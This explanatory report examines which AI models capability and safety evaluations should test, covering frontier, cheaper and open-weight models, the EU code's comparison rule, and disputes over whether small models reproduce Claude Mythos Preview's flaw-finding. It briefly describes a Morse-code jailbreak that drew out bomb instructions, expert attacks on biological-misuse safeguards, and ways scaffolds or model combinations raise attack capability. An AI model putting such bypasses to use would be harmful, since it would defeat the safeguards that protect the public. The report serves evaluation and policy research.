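# Which AI systems capability evaluation should cover: frontier, sub-frontier and specialised models

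## What capability evaluations measure and which systems they usually test

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when given a fair or strong chance to succeed. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. They often test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or whether it could carry out long tasks without supervision. The results affect whether a model goes on sale and with what protections. The best-known programmes concentrate on the newest and strongest general-purpose language models. People also use cheaper models, older models and systems built for a single job, such as predicting the shape of a protein, so evaluators must choose which of these to test, and people who rely on the results must judge how far they apply to untested systems.

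### What counts as a capability

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition on which a machine-learning system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". "Trying" need not imply that the machine has intentions. In practice, it means that the testers have set up the prompt, tools and instructions so that the output is a real attempt. Testers observe only performance, meaning success or failure on particular occasions, and infer the capability from it. A success shows that the system can do the task, once the testers have excluded luck and leaked answers, but a failure is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the prompt might have been poor, a tool might have been missing or the model might have refused to answer.

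Elicitation is the work testers do to rule out those other explanations. They improve the prompts, train the model further, or build a better scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it run commands or split a task into steps. The gains can be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how two weeks of work on one leading model's scaffold raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points, with the underlying model unchanged. With the better scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the text budget it needed with the ordinary one. The Institute says it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests and does not always build scaffolds to suit them, so its figures may understate what the models can do. A capability score therefore depends on the testers' effort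 as well as the model, and two models can be compared fairly only if testers put similar effort into each.

### Behaviour, safeguards and harm in use

A model can be capable of something without tending to do it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that can teach someone to develop a bioweapon but refrains. Researchers call a model's tendencies propensities and measure them with behavioural tests.

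The difference has a mathematical form, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out. A standard model of capability gives the chance of success on a task as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the odds change as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b the chance is one half, and more ability never lowers it. A propensity can do damage in both directions, so the authors multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit:

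P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_lower)) · σ(a(b_upper − θ)), where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency.

The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A model that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that too much of the trait never hurts performance, the formula reduces to the one for capability. In experiments on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either alone.

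The difference between capability and behaviour affects which systems to test. Capability can be ranked from lower to higher, so it makes sense to ask whether a weaker model falls below a stronger one. A reassuring behavioural result for one model gives no general reason to expect the same of a less capable one, because behaviour has no such ranking.

Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and account monitoring stop a capable system from being useful to an attacker. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most capable models, separates them from capability tests by timing and method. Under this taxonomy, testers look for the upper limit of a capability after the model has learned to follow instructions but before the developer adds guardrails, and they may use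 fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds. They test the safeguards afterwards, mainly with prompts. The unit of measurement can also differ. When the UK AI Security Institute attacked the biological-misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart, it recorded how long an expert took to break them. One took about ten minutes and the other more than seven hours. Neither time measures how accurate the extracted answers were or whether a novice could have used them.

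Harm in use depends on people as well as on the model. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) objects that capability and behaviour tests mostly examine isolated prompts and responses, without the interface, the user or the purpose. The Institute's own research on persuasion shows that a rise in a capability score is not itself a measurement of harm. Larger models shifted people's political attitudes more in conversation, but in a separate experiment, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the web themselves. The Institute notes that other studies have found worse effects, so the experiment does not show that chatbots are harmless.

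Uplift studies compare people who have access to a model with people who have only ordinary resources. In one, the Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. Uplift studies are a borderline case, but they belong with capability evaluation because participants work on a set task under test conditions. They do not measure how many people outside the study attempt the same task.

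### Frontier, sub-frontier and specialised systems

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on a widely used composite of benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A sub-frontier model is also general-purpose but less capable, and often cheaper and more widely used. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, is an example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its frontier model and Sol as its efficient model for everyday work. Sol scored five points lower than Astra on the composite and costs a quarter as much per unit of text.

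The set of models that count as frontier changes quickly. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, tied for first place when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on 9 September 2026. By 17 November, less than ten weeks later, at least four models ranked above it, and Sol matched its score at about 15% of the cost per task. If a programme defines its scope as "frontier models", the list of models it covers will therefore change, and a model can drop out of scope while customers are still adopting it.

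The boundary between frontier and sub-frontier models also depends on the measure used. The October version of the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model with a lower average may still lead in one area. In the same company's preview of a robotics test, Sol scored 78 and Claude Fable 5.2, the overall leader, scored 75. The gap is small and the test is new, but "sub-frontier" describes a model's average performance, not its performance on every skill.

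A specialised system is one built for a single task or domain, such as driving, image generation or protein design. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, fits that description, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it as general-purpose AI, together with Evo 2, another biological model, and several image generators. The report's reason is that researchers can adapt such models to many tasks, for instance predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind to them. That is a defensible reading of "general", but it means that two programmes can both promise to cover general-purpose AI and disagree about whether a biological model is included. The term "frontier" is just as ambiguous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for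 general-purpose systems able to perform a wide range of tasks. This definition doesn't require a system to be near the top in capability, so Sol would qualify.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of open-source models also release the code and details of the training. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards cheaply. Open-weight models may be general or specialised and could in principle be at the frontier, but in October 2026 the best of them scored 12 points below the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index.

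Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers can estimate it before testing a model, so companies and lawmakers use it to decide which models to examine more closely. It is a rough guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation while the model is answering.

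### What the main programmes test

The UK AI Security Institute reports research on more than 30 frontier systems. Its trends report concentrates on general-purpose language models released between 2022 and October 2025 that were at the frontier and most likely to be used in high-stakes settings. The Institute tests open models "where relevant" to see how capabilities spread. It also studies safeguards and effects on society, but the range of systems it covers is narrow. Many of the report's charts plot the best result so far, and the report does not name individual models, so readers cannot find out how a particular cheaper model performed.

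In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of a single new release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks. In the comparison, two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

For what companies do, the fullest account is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from April 2025. It describes emerging practice, mainly among the Forum's own members, and binds nobody. The members look for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, above all in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. The effort they spend depends on how strong they expect the model to be:

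- Models that they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad benchmarks typically skip the assessment, and the early screening itself counts as the evidence of low risk. Some developers also set a level of training compute below which a model is exempt.
- Other sub-frontier models usually get a relative assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower than one the developer has already judged safe, that can settle the matter, and the mostly automated tests take days.
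- Models nearer a level of concern face tests for the particular skills that experts think now hold attackers back. These can take a couple of weeks or longer. If no such obstacle remains, the developer may simulate large parts of an attack, with and without the model's help.

The Forum does not extend the compute exemption to models with specialised capabilities, such as one trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also says that a new ability useful in laboratory work could justify thorough testing of a model that scores below the frontier on general benchmarks. So the Forum, an industry body, does not treat general capability as a complete guide to danger. The report does not cover the effectiveness of new safeguards, the alignment of models or the monitoring of harm after release.

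The *International AI Safety Report* reviews evidence and runs no tests, but governments use it to see what is known. Its stated scope is general-purpose AI, and it concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks arising at the frontier of capability. The 2025 edition was broader and also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the focus because scientific understanding is thinnest at the frontier and other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, can take up the broader concerns. This division of labour is sound, provided that those bodies do cover them.

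### Weaker, narrower or not new

An evaluation programme can leave out a system because it is weaker than the models under test, narrower, or not new. People tend to group these reasons under the phrase "not frontier", but each needs a different justification.

The usual justification for not testing a weaker model is the upper-bound argument: if the strongest model cannot do something dangerous, weaker ones cannot either. The Forum's relative assessments apply a version of it. The argument holds only if the strongest model has failed the task and is also the strongest at the skill in question, and it concerns only capability. If the frontier model succeeds at the dangerous task, its result does not show whether the model below it can do the same. Some would add that frontier models matter most because use is moving towards them, as some evidence from businesses suggests. OpenAI's *The demand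 for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. However, these are growth rates at one company, and they do not show what share of use the weaker models still have.

The upper-bound argument does not justify leaving out a narrower system, because a specialised model is not simply a weaker version of a general one. AlphaFold 3 cannot draft a contract, and a low score on a general index would not show how capable it is in biology. An evaluation programme should omit such a model only if it has reason to think the domain is harmless or knows that somebody else is testing the model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing standards for managing AI risk were mostly written with narrow systems in mind. But the standards they cite, such as ISO/IEC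 42001, cover how an organisation manages risk, and following them does not measure what a biological model can do.

An older model may have passed every test available when it came out, and the case for not retesting it depends on that result still holding. The Forum itself suggests that results should be valid only for a limited period, because outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The Institute's data on a software-engineering benchmark support this. In the past, a new top model with a basic scaffold performed worse than the previous generation's best model with the best scaffold built for it, although the gap has recently been shrinking. Flaws in a model's protections can also go unnoticed until after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions one such flaw, in a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions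 to anyone who asked in Morse code.

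## Checking whether a test of the strongest model also covers weaker ones

If the strongest model fails at a dangerous task, a programme may not need to test weaker models on it. This upper-bound argument also depends on how hard the testers tried to get the strongest model to succeed, whether the models rank the same way on that task as they do overall, and what help people can give the weaker ones. There are also other reasons to concentrate on the frontier.

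### The case for testing only the frontier

The strongest model usually acquires a dangerous ability first, so testing it gives the earliest warning. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, across every major operating system and web browser. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* disputes many of the conclusions people drew from the announcement but accepts that the results were real. Anthropic limited access to the model and formed a consortium to find and patch flaws in critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. This let defenders start work before comparable models became common. A programme that tested only cheap, widely used models would have discovered the ability later, when attackers could already buy access to it.

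Thorough testing also takes a long time. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Few programmes could spend that long on every model on the market. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter argued for a narrow scope in a statement that accompanies the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass that mark within a few years. They wanted the Commission to enforce the obligations only for risks specific to the frontier.

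The Act supports their reading, because it defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, though, a danger could fall outside that definition once enough cheaper models pose it, which is when the most people can cause the harm.

The case for testing the strongest model as an early warning is strong for abilities that grow with general capability. It is weaker for abilities that appear first in a small or specialised model, and it depends on testers having access to the strongest model. In May 2026, Anthropic's most capable public model, Claude Opus 4.8, was weaker than Mythos Preview, so outside evaluators who could test only public products could not have got the warning from their own tests.

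### The upper-bound argument in steps

Early warning concerns abilities that cheaper models may acquire later. The upper-bound argument concerns what they can do now. Let F be the strongest model and W a weaker one. Let h be the help a model receives, such as prompts, tools, extra training or other models working alongside it, and let h₀ be the help the testers gave F. A(F, h) is F's ability at one particular task with help h, and d is the level of ability at which the task becomes dangerous. The argument then runs:

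1. F fell short of the danger level in the test: A(F, h₀) < d.
2. The elicitation condition: nobody else could get more out of F than the testers did, so A(F, h) ≤ A(F, h₀).
3. The ranking condition: with equal help, W is no better at this task than F, so A(W, h) ≤ A(F, h).
4. The equal-help condition: nobody can give W a kind of help that F could not also have received.
5. Therefore W falls short as well: A(W, h) ≤ A(F, h) ≤ A(F, h₀) < d.

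The conclusion follows from the premises, but how closely they must hold depends on how far F fell below the danger level. If F was far below it, W could get a good deal of special help and still fall short, but if F nearly reached it, a small violation of any premise is enough to invalidate the argument.

The ranking condition must hold for the dangerous task itself, which a general index cannot establish. Anthropic's reports show how much the order of models can vary between domains. In July 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its strongest model on general release, yet found its abilities in AI research comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. In cybersecurity, however, Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every test. Developers can also change the order on purpose. The company's announcement,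 quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, mentions experiments during training to reduce that model's cyber abilities in particular. If such efforts work, a model that is weaker in general but was not trained this way might outperform it on the dangerous task.

Testers often fall short of the elicitation condition because they don't train the model for the dangerous task. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained this way, and found limited evidence that it had done so. Skipping this training may do little harm if F is a closed model that outsiders cannot retrain. It matters more when testers use F's result to clear an open-weight model W, because anyone can fine-tune W, which could then outperform F's score without fine-tuning.

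The equal-help condition is the hardest to check because it covers help that nobody has invented yet. Specialised training can make a small model better than a general one in a particular domain, and a modest language model can use a protein design tool for the difficult part of a task.

Testers can't use this argument to infer anything about W once F passes the danger level. If the conditions hold, F can do any task that W can do, so a task that W passes and F fails shows that at least one condition is false. A programme can look for such tasks with little extra effort by running a few weaker models on the same tests.

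Developers already reason this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on the tests the company ran before release, puts the model's capabilities between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview and concludes that the model does not change the company's assessment of the risk from automated research. Anthropic's policy requires a new published risk analysis only if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reaches the same conclusion about a model from a less capable class. Anthropic still tested both models. A developer has to measure a weaker model to know that it is weaker, so it can use this argument to skip only the tests that take the most resources. Even with the ranking, Anthropic had to consider further routes to harm from Opus 4.8, such as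 the model undermining decisions inside major governments, because the company was putting it on general release.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws, so only direct tests could show whether cheaper models could do the same. Several security companies ran such tests, and their results look contradictory.

Fort founded AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. He isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models in a single request, without tools. All eight detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest of them uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the units of text developers charge for. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, one model recovered the full analysis, a second recovered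 part of it, and another classed the code as robust. Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

Critics objected to the hints, the false alarms and the lack of working attacks, and pointed out that the conclusion suits AISLE's business. Fort conceded much of this. He had given the models the vulnerable function directly, often with a hint about what to consider, and he describes their performance as an upper limit on how well they would do in a fully autonomous search.

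The false alarms are the most serious problem with the headline result of "eight out of eight". After a reader raised the problem, Fort repaired the flaw in the FreeBSD code and tested six models on it three times each. Only one recognised the repaired code as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. If a model reports a flaw in both the broken and the repaired version, its success on the broken version is poor evidence that it understood the flaw. The headline result therefore overstates how many of the models could do the task.

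Fort also asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their reasoning was often good, but none found Mythos's solution to the main practical obstacle, and he did not run the alternatives they proposed. The gap between models may be widest in exploiting flaws. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times.

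Ten days after the Mythos announcement, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a test that gave models far less help. Semgrep, which also sells security software, tested three leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two from open-source developers (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus). Each model had eight attempts at each flaw. When the researchers supplied a whole file and asked for the vulnerability, no model gave a completely correct answer for either flaw. Qwen did best on OpenBSD, mentioning the right function in all eight attempts but making it the main finding only once. Opus and Gemini never identified it.

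When Semgrep narrowed the search to a single function, the models did much better. Opus and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of how it worked in all eight attempts, and Qwen did so in six. On the OpenBSD function, Opus and Qwen got most of the answer in nearly every attempt, while Gemini missed the flaw every time. Gemini, a leading general model, therefore did worse than the cheaper Qwen on the same task with the same prompt, which clearly violates the ranking condition.

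The tests measure different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile. AISLE's design can show that a cheap model has one part of the skill, analysing suspicious code that somebody else has found, but not that it would find the flaw starting from an entire operating system. Having that one part is still a real concern if an attacker can supply the rest, and Semgrep's own results suggest that a conventional program that first picks out likely targets helps a great deal.

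Semgrep's whole-file test can show that in April 2026 a simple prompt to an ordinary model was not enough to find the flaws. Those models might still have been able to find them, because eight attempts with a plain prompt are weak elicitation. Semgrep also did not run Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so the comparison with Mythos relies on Anthropic's account of how its model found the flaws.

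Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* uses a third design, which lies between the other two. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 as agents and divided the code into chunks by a standard procedure. They concluded that the abilities were already available in public models. This design can show what a competent team could do with products already on the market, which is closer to what a defender wants to know. However, both models were near the frontier, so the result is weak evidence about the very cheap models in AISLE's test.

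None of these experiments measured whether a cheap model could produce a working attack. Semgrep's *Mythos* points out that this was Mythos's biggest advance. The evidence from April shows only that cheaper models already had some of the analytical skill; nobody had shown that they had the whole ability. An evaluator who wants to settle this question should give weaker models a full search system, include repaired code as a control and count only exploits that run.

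In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reported a larger comparison on one common type of flaw, in which a program lets users access other people's records. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 cases in four codebases. Precision is the share of a model's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it found.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
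|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 71.3% | 11.7% |

Mythos came 15th of 17 on recall, but this is weak evidence because Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored its output by a different method from the others. Mythos also found only about three fewer flaws than GLM 5.2. The comparisons within a model family are cleaner. Opus 4.8 found fewer flaws than Opus 4.7, and GLM 5.3 fewer than GLM 5.2, although one would expect newer models to do better. The surrounding software made a larger difference than any of these, with GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varying 6.5-fold across three set-ups. Unless testers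 hold the set-up constant, they cannot tell whether a difference in recall comes from the model or the software.

### What single-model scores miss when people combine models

Attackers can send each part of a job to whichever model does it best, or ask several models and keep the answer that works. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated how much difference this could make. They ran 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, and each model attempted each question ten times. The benchmarks covered coding, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, following instructions and tasks for agents.

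A normal leaderboard averages each model's results over all the questions and then picks the best model. Fowler and colleagues reversed the order, picking the best model for each question and then averaging. If μ(n, l) is the chance that model l answers question n correctly, and there are N questions, the two scores are:

best single model = max over l of [(1/N) Σₙ μ(n, l)]

best choice per question = (1/N) Σₙ [max over l of μ(n, l)]

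The second score is never lower than the first, and the two are equal only if one model is at least as good as the others on every question. The gap between them therefore measures how far the ranking condition fails. With only ten attempts per question, some models look best by luck, so the researchers corrected for that.

After the correction, choosing the best model for each question cut the error rate by 54% on average. The reduction was 82% when every model also had ten attempts and a perfect judge picked out a correct answer.

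The 54% is an average of the error reductions on individual benchmarks, and it gives a lot of weight to tests that the best model had nearly mastered. On one Python coding test, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.5%, an 80% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models have to complete longer tasks on a computer, it rose from 40.8% to 49.0%, a 14% reduction. Average accuracy across all the benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%. Harmful projects that take many steps probably resemble Terminal-Bench more than the short coding questions. However, the researchers used one model throughout each run and think that switching partway could help more.

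The 82% result depends on a judge that never errs and costs nothing. The gain comes from repetition. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, but this helps only someone who can recognise the success. The concern is therefore greater in cybersecurity, where an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, than in biology, where checking a protocol may take weeks in a laboratory. On average, this approach also cost about 55 times as much as using the single best model once.

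The study is also hard to apply to the upper-bound argument because its pool of 21 models included the best single model on each benchmark. It therefore does not show that weaker models can beat the strongest one without its help. Showing that would require repeating the analysis with the strongest model removed. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) is somewhat more suggestive. It compared combinations drawn from 71 models and found that a group could reach a given level of prediction error with fewer total parameters than a single model. But it too assumed an ideal choice among the models' outputs, and prediction error is a very different measure from success at a dangerous task.

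Given these studies, it is unsafe to assume that the best score from a single model is the limit of what people can do with the available models, but the studies do not provide a number that an evaluator could add to a frontier model's score to correct it. In simulations, Fowler and colleagues found that the gain from combining models grew with the variety of topics in the workload and was smallest when all the questions concerned one topic. Combining models should therefore matter most for projects that need several different skills, so evaluators should test groups of weaker models together for those projects.

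### Gains that arise outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a broader account of how a model can become more capable without any change to its underlying training. The authors work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They call these improvements non-model gains and describe three main kinds:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computation while the model is answering, through longer reasoning or many parallel attempts.
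- Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow use.
- Asset gain comes from something the developer and testers do not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

Inference gain is most directly relevant to weaker models. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a four-billion-parameter model perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gains can spread quickly because anyone can copy a good scaffold once somebody publishes how to build it.

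Such gains don't always favour the weaker model. If the same scaffold improves F and W equally, the ranking stays the same, and the testers only need to retest F with the scaffold. If the scaffold helps W more than F, the ranking may change, in which case they need to test W directly. Other gains favour the stronger model. Goemans and colleagues note that extra computation did little for earlier models, and that complex systems of agents may benefit most from a very capable model at their centre. In those cases the gap between frontier and weaker models grows, and the ranking condition is more likely to hold.

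Asset gain is harder to handle because testers cannot reproduce it. Few users hold the assets, but they may include governments with weapons programmes. Testing a frontier model without these assets cannot cover a weaker model that has them.

Goemans and colleagues accept that a model's underlying ability still matters and that testing before release should continue. They also describe a better question for testers, which developers increasingly ask: what could an actor with given resources get from the model in a given time? With this question, a tester can meet the elicitation condition by matching the budget and skills of a plausible attacker, whereas nobody can show that F would fail with every conceivable kind of help. The result then covers weaker models only for attackers with no more than those resources, and it needs renewing when better methods take few resources to use.

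### The argument as a rule: "similarly safe or safer" models

The European code has a formal procedure for comparing models. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model and skip some of the work the code would otherwise require. The company judges each type of risk separately, which is sensible because models can rank differently on different risks. For example, a new model might qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

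To serve as a safe reference, a model must either have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The company must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Under the European Commission's text, the new model then has to meet three requirements:

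- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their design, tendencies, safeguards or the access and tools they have, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

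Companies must allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, they have six months to find another or to complete the assessments they skipped.

A company that meets the requirements does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk, or give them free access to the model after its release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it also does not have to publish summaries of its risk reports. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, the two smaller models need little further work.

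This goes further than the upper-bound argument, because a reference model need not have failed a dangerous task. It may be able to do the task and still have acceptable risks because its safeguards work. Then the weaker model is acceptable only if its own safeguards work as well. The code refers to known differences in safeguards, but a company that has not attacked the weaker model's safeguards may not know of any. The rule for older models is even less strict, since a model could become a reference because it was on sale before July 2025, even if nobody had shown that it lacked a dangerous ability.

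The wording matters for open-weight models. The Commission's PDF of 10 July 2025 lists "affordances", which include a model's access to tools and computing power, among the differences that a company must consider. The Future of Life Institute's web version omits the word from that requirement but is more specific about benchmarks, specifying tests of both general and risk-related capabilities. Both versions also cover other reasonable grounds for concern. If a company assesses a larger model that it keeps closed and then releases the weights of a smaller one, it should treat the release as a material difference under either version, because outsiders can fine-tune the smaller model in ways they cannot fine-tune the larger one.

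The code's rules on protecting models from theft use a similar comparison for a different purpose. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. That holds if the downloadable model is better at everything the thief might want, but the exemption refers only to "capabilities" and doesn't say how to compare two models that are each better at different things.

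## Measuring how soon capabilities reach cheap and open models

Once a frontier model can do a dangerous task, evaluators can no longer use its result to rule out that ability in less capable models, but they can use past releases to roughly estimate how long those models will take to catch up. This delay is called the capability lag. It can help an evaluation programme decide when to start testing cheap and open-weight models, and help defenders judge how long they have to prepare. Recent estimates for the best open-weight models range from about three to ten months, depending on the test and on what the researchers count as catching up.

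### How to calculate the lag

1. Fix a test, including the tools, the number of attempts and the text budget that every model gets.
2. Choose a score and find the date when a frontier model first reached it.
3. Find the date when an open-weight model, or a model below a set price, first reached the same score.
4. Subtract the earlier date from the later one.

*How far behind are open models* applies this procedure to 17 benchmarks, usually with a threshold at every five percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it was released on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, crossed the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those scores was 4.3 months.

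The weak point is that few benchmarks include every model. If an untested model would have reached a score first, the date recorded for that score is wrong. The authors therefore discarded any threshold that an untested model would probably have reached first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about which thresholds to discard, and the authors overruled some of them, so another team could get somewhat different numbers from the same data.

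The 4.3-month figure is the age, in January 2025, of the frontier performance that open models had matched. It does not show how long open models will take to match today's frontier, because the calculation leaves out every score that no open model has reached. For those scores, a tester knows only that the lag is at least the time since a frontier model first reached them.

A lag in months also differs from a gap in points, which is the difference between the best frontier score and the best follower's score on the same day. If the frontier gains r points a year and the follower is L months behind, then roughly:

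gap = r × L / 12

If cheap and open models trail the frontier by a constant four months, the gap is 4.7 points when the frontier gains 14 points a year and 9.3 points when it gains 28. The gap can therefore double while the lag stays the same. A constant gap of 8 points is a lag of 6.9 months at the slower rate and 3.4 months at the faster one, so a shrinking lag may only mean that the frontier has sped up. Defenders need the lag in months to plan their work, while the gap in points shows how much weaker the cheap model is today.

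### The UK study of open-weight models in cybersecurity

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) directly measured the lag for a dangerous skill. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, and GLM-5.2, released in June, each a candidate for the best open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out.

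The first test used 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a compiled program does, and cryptography. Of these, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

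The second test was an attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not at the cyber frontier.

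AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had found internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 fits this range on both tests, but V4-Pro's lag on the network must have been more than seven months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. Even so, a real attack is more like the network test than a set of separate exercises, so a programme concerned with autonomous attacks should not plan around the four-month figure alone.

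The open-weight models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Narrow task, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| 100-million-token network run, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | about $85 | about $46 |
| 100-million-token network run, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 | $1.19 |

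On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. That figure is a poor guide to costs on harder tasks, where a cheap model may need many attempts. The network figures compare the price of the same amount of text, but V4-Pro made less progress with that amount. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, whose prices may differ.

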